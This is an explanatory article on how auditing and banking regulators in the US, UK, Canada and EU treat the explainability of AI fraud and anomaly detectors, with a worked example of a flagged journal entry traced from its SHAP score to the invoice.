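In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use a program to select items for further investigation, they must consider whether those items reveal a misstatement, a weak control or a risk that the team had missed. If auditors use one procedure for two purposes, such as assessing risk and obtaining evidence about individual entries, they must achieve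 both. Scoring a ledger for anomalies usually only helps them assess risk.

### The UK's guidance on AI tools

The FRC comes closest to asking for an explanation. Its 2025 guidance on AI in audit expects firms to document how they made a tool "appropriately explainable". The right level of explainability depends on how they use the tool. The FRC counts a tool as explainable if people can understand its behaviour or decisions, even if they can't follow its inner workings. It accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations, so SHAP and LIME qualify. The guidance is not binding, and the FRC assesses firms only against the auditing standards.

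A firm can keep most of the documentation in its central records, including how the tool works, how the firm tested it and how it trains staff not to follow the tool blindly. The file for each audit should show what the tool does, why the team thought it suitable, how the team made sure the data were complete, and how it used the output. A firm that buys a tool may have to judge its explainability from whatever information the supplier provides.

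A team that runs the tool several times can decide whether to record each run or only the last. The explainer's top reason can change between runs, so a team that reruns it until the reason looks sensible and files only the last run may give a false impression of certainty.

The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) reviewed how the largest UK firms approve such tools, including those that analyse journal entries. It found that the firms had no formal way of measuring how the tools affected audit quality, so a firm may have a well-documented, explainable tool without knowing whether it improves audits.

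The FRC extended its advice to language models in March 2026 with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which warns that an auditor may treat a tool's output as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform the auditor's judgement. The guidance adds that a tool may produce results for every item in a population, but these may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing. For example, a detector that covers 300,000 entries provides less information about each one than an invoice would. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* states that the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit's quality.

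The FRC suggests that a firm could have the tool show the chain of thought behind an output to stop auditors misreading it, but this needs caution. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that a language model's stated reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. An auditor who reads the chain of thought as a record of the model's decision could be more misled than one who sees only the answer.

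The tool for summarising board minutes in the FRC's worked example offers better protection, because its language model must cite a numbered passage of the minutes for everything in the summary.

### One flag, from score to invoice

An auditor can easily mistake an attribution, which describes a model, for audit evidence, which has to be about a transaction, as a case file shows.

Suppose a manufacturer's ledger contains an entry, posted at 19:40 on 30 December, that adds €64,000 to both repair costs and the amount owed to a supplier. The detector uses only the account, the user and the posting time. It gives the entry a score of 0.90, against an average of 0.10, with SHAP values of 0.333 for the account, 0.333 for the user and 0.133 for the time.

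The auditor first tests the attribution by replacing the user with other users from the ledger. The average score falls to 0.20, so the user did affect the score. Personnel records show that the user moved from sales to maintenance in November, which explains why they had never posted repairs before.

The facts are now consistent, and the auditor could write: "Flagged because the user was new to this account. Transfer confirmed by personnel records. No further work needed." Another auditor could easily follow this note, and what it says about the flag is true, but nobody has examined the repair.

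The auditor who continues finds the following:

| Item in the file | What it shows | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.90 | The entry is unusual for this ledger | Model |
| SHAP values | The account and user raised the score most | Model |
| New score of 0.20 with other users | The score did depend on the user | Model |
| Personnel record | Why the user was new to the account | User |
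| Invoice for €46,000 | What the supplier charged | Transaction |
| Purchase order for €46,000, signed by the plant manager | What the company approved | Transaction |
| Engineer's report dated 16 December | The repair took place in the right year | Transaction |
| Bank statement for January | The company paid €46,000 | Transaction |

The user had swapped two digits, so repair costs and the debt to the supplier were both €18,000 too high. No attribution could have pointed to this error, because the detector didn't use the amount. Even if it had, the amount might have received a share close to zero, because €64,000 could be an ordinary sum for repairs.

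The attribution was still useful because it led the auditor to a person who was new to the work and therefore more likely to make mistakes. The auditor can now check that user's other entries since November. In the file, the auditor would conclude that the entry was wrong by €18,000, that the documents point to a typing error, and that the company has corrected it.

The amount paid matters for that conclusion, because if the company had paid €64,000 against an invoice for €46,000, the auditor would have to ask who received the extra money. The auditor would then normally raise the matter with managers at least one level above those who seem to be involved, as the IAASB advises.

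If a team uses attributions to group flagged entries, for example by putting together all those made by recently transferred staff, it is a mistake to skip the invoice for an entry in the test sample because the group has a harmless explanation. It is also a mistake to skip the invoice for a sampled entry that wasn't flagged, since a low score means only that the entry resembles others in the ledger.

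### Model testing at banks

US bank supervisors have traditionally dealt with opaque models through model risk management, the practice of testing and controlling models whose errors could harm the bank. Their main text was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Technical papers that cite SR 11-7 as a current requirement are out of date.

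The change also removed a more explicit test of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2021 OCC handbook that required checking whether the level of explainability suited the model's use when a model was hard to evaluate. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists this handbook among the withdrawn texts, along with a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

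The Federal Reserve's new guidance focuses on whether a model works as intended. Validators should examine its design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it for deterioration. For a fraud model, that means checking alerts against what investigators later found. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance lists interpretability measures as one option, along with comparison with other models. Attribution is better suited to this purpose than to reviewing a single alert. The sections on validation, monitoring and documentation don't require a reason for each alert.

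The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The guidance also covers only part of a modern alert system. A fixed rule, such as "flag cash payments above $9,000", usually falls outside its definition of a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. In a system like the one for money mules described earlier, it would cover the classifier but not the language model that writes the explanation the investigator reads. The agencies leave the bank to decide how to control the language model.

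Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes that date as a deadline for banks and insurers to prove how their AI makes decisions. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the November 2023 draft was more modest and expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand a model. A bank can do that without giving a reason for each alert.

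The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has a Travel Rule on the sender and recipient information that must accompany a transfer. Some writers also cite this rule as a requirement to explain alerts, but a bank can comply with it without explaining any.

### What customers can ask for in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and applied in stages, sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* (Damen, Wiersma and Aydin) describes two of these requirements that concern explanations. Suppliers of high-risk systems must provide documentation that users without specialist AI knowledge can understand. People affected by decisions made with most of these systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

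These duties mostly don't cover fraud detection. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A customer can therefore ask for reasons under the Act when a credit score leads to a refused loan, but generally not when a fraud model blocks a payment. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so a bank that also used its fraud scores to decide on loans would probably lose the exception.

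Damen and colleagues at the consulting firm Protiviti argue that all AI systems will indirectly need some explainability, partly because anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach of the Act. This seems too strong for fraud detection, because a right to complain pressures a bank to keep good records but doesn't entitle the customer to the reasons for a score.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. It also requires companies to provide meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, but doesn't specify how.

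For ordinary customers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest statements such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". This works for loans because the bank is happy for customers to reduce their debts. A similar statement about a blocked payment, such as "the payment would have gone through at €400", would show a fraudster how to succeed next time. A bank therefore has good reason to give its investigators more detail than it gives its customers.

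The texts concern different things, which is easiest to see side by side:

| Text | Status | Reason for each flag | Testing of the model | Record of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA (UK) 230 | Periods beginning from 15 December 2019 | Not required | Not covered | Required for significant matters |
| ISA 240 (Revised) | Periods beginning from 15 December 2026 | Not required | Not covered | Required |
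| PCAOB amendments | Financial years beginning from 15 December 2025 | Not required, but auditors must investigate the items | Not covered | Required by a separate standard |
| FRC guidance on AI in audit | Published June 2025, not binding | Expected where the tool's use calls for it | Expected | Expected |
| US model-risk guidance | Issued 17 April 2026, not enforceable | Not requested | Main subject | Covers decisions about the model |
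| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Draft asked for an understandable model | Main subject | Covers decisions about the model |
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | On request, for most high-risk uses | Required for high-risk uses | Human oversight required for high-risk uses |

### How much explanation should an accurate but opaque model need?

Supervisors disagree about how well a firm must understand a model it buys. The strictest position reported by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues is from the United Arab Emirates' central bank, whose standards treat a bought-in model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. The same rule would exclude much of the AI already used in the UK. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers.

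Other supervisors adjust their requirements to how a model is used. Switzerland's FINMA looks more closely at explainability when a firm has to justify its decisions to clients, employees, auditors or the supervisor. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary, notes that FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use complex models only to challenge or refine simpler ones. An audit firm that runs a neural network alongside its fixed rules is doing something similar.

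Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators should accept opaque models more readily. They note the irony that, under existing rules, a model is rated riskier if people can't explain it, and the explainability requirements then apply to it more intensively. They would allow a model that falls somewhat short of the usual explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and an automatic stop. For example, a payment company might switch to a simpler model if the share of blocked payments suddenly tripled.

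The industry accepts, at least in principle, that it must explain its models. In *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Explainability* (2021), a note from the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association, practitioners describe explainability as a matter of trust with customers and regulators. By 2025, explainability was the issue firms raised most often when discussing AI with supervisors, according to a survey by the IIF and the accounting firm EY that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Firms want to use the more accurate models but find it hard to show that these meet the rules.

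The argument for flexibility, that banning opaque models could let more fraud through, assumes that these models are more accurate, which isn't always the case. In the payroll-fraud experiment, boosted trees with readable counts outperformed the graph neural network. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank to compare the two kinds of model before using an opaque one, and the European Banking Authority has suggested that banks avoid unnecessary complexity.

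Banks can at least make the comparison, because their investigators' findings show which alerts were genuine. Auditors rarely have such labels, and even in tests with planted anomalies, which detector performed best depended on the measure used. An audit firm would therefore struggle to prove that its opaque detector is unambiguously better than the alternatives.

The audit firm may not need to prove that if its staff check the flagged entries against documents. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with other procedures. A detector that clearly beats random sampling is useful whether or not anyone can explain its scores. If it flags a harmless entry for an unclear reason, the auditor loses some time checking an invoice.

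A model's opacity does more harm when nobody checks the transaction afterwards. A payment company that blocks a card payment within a fraction of a second has no invoice to check, and a mistake harms the customer. An audit team that treats unflagged entries as cleared doesn't check them either.
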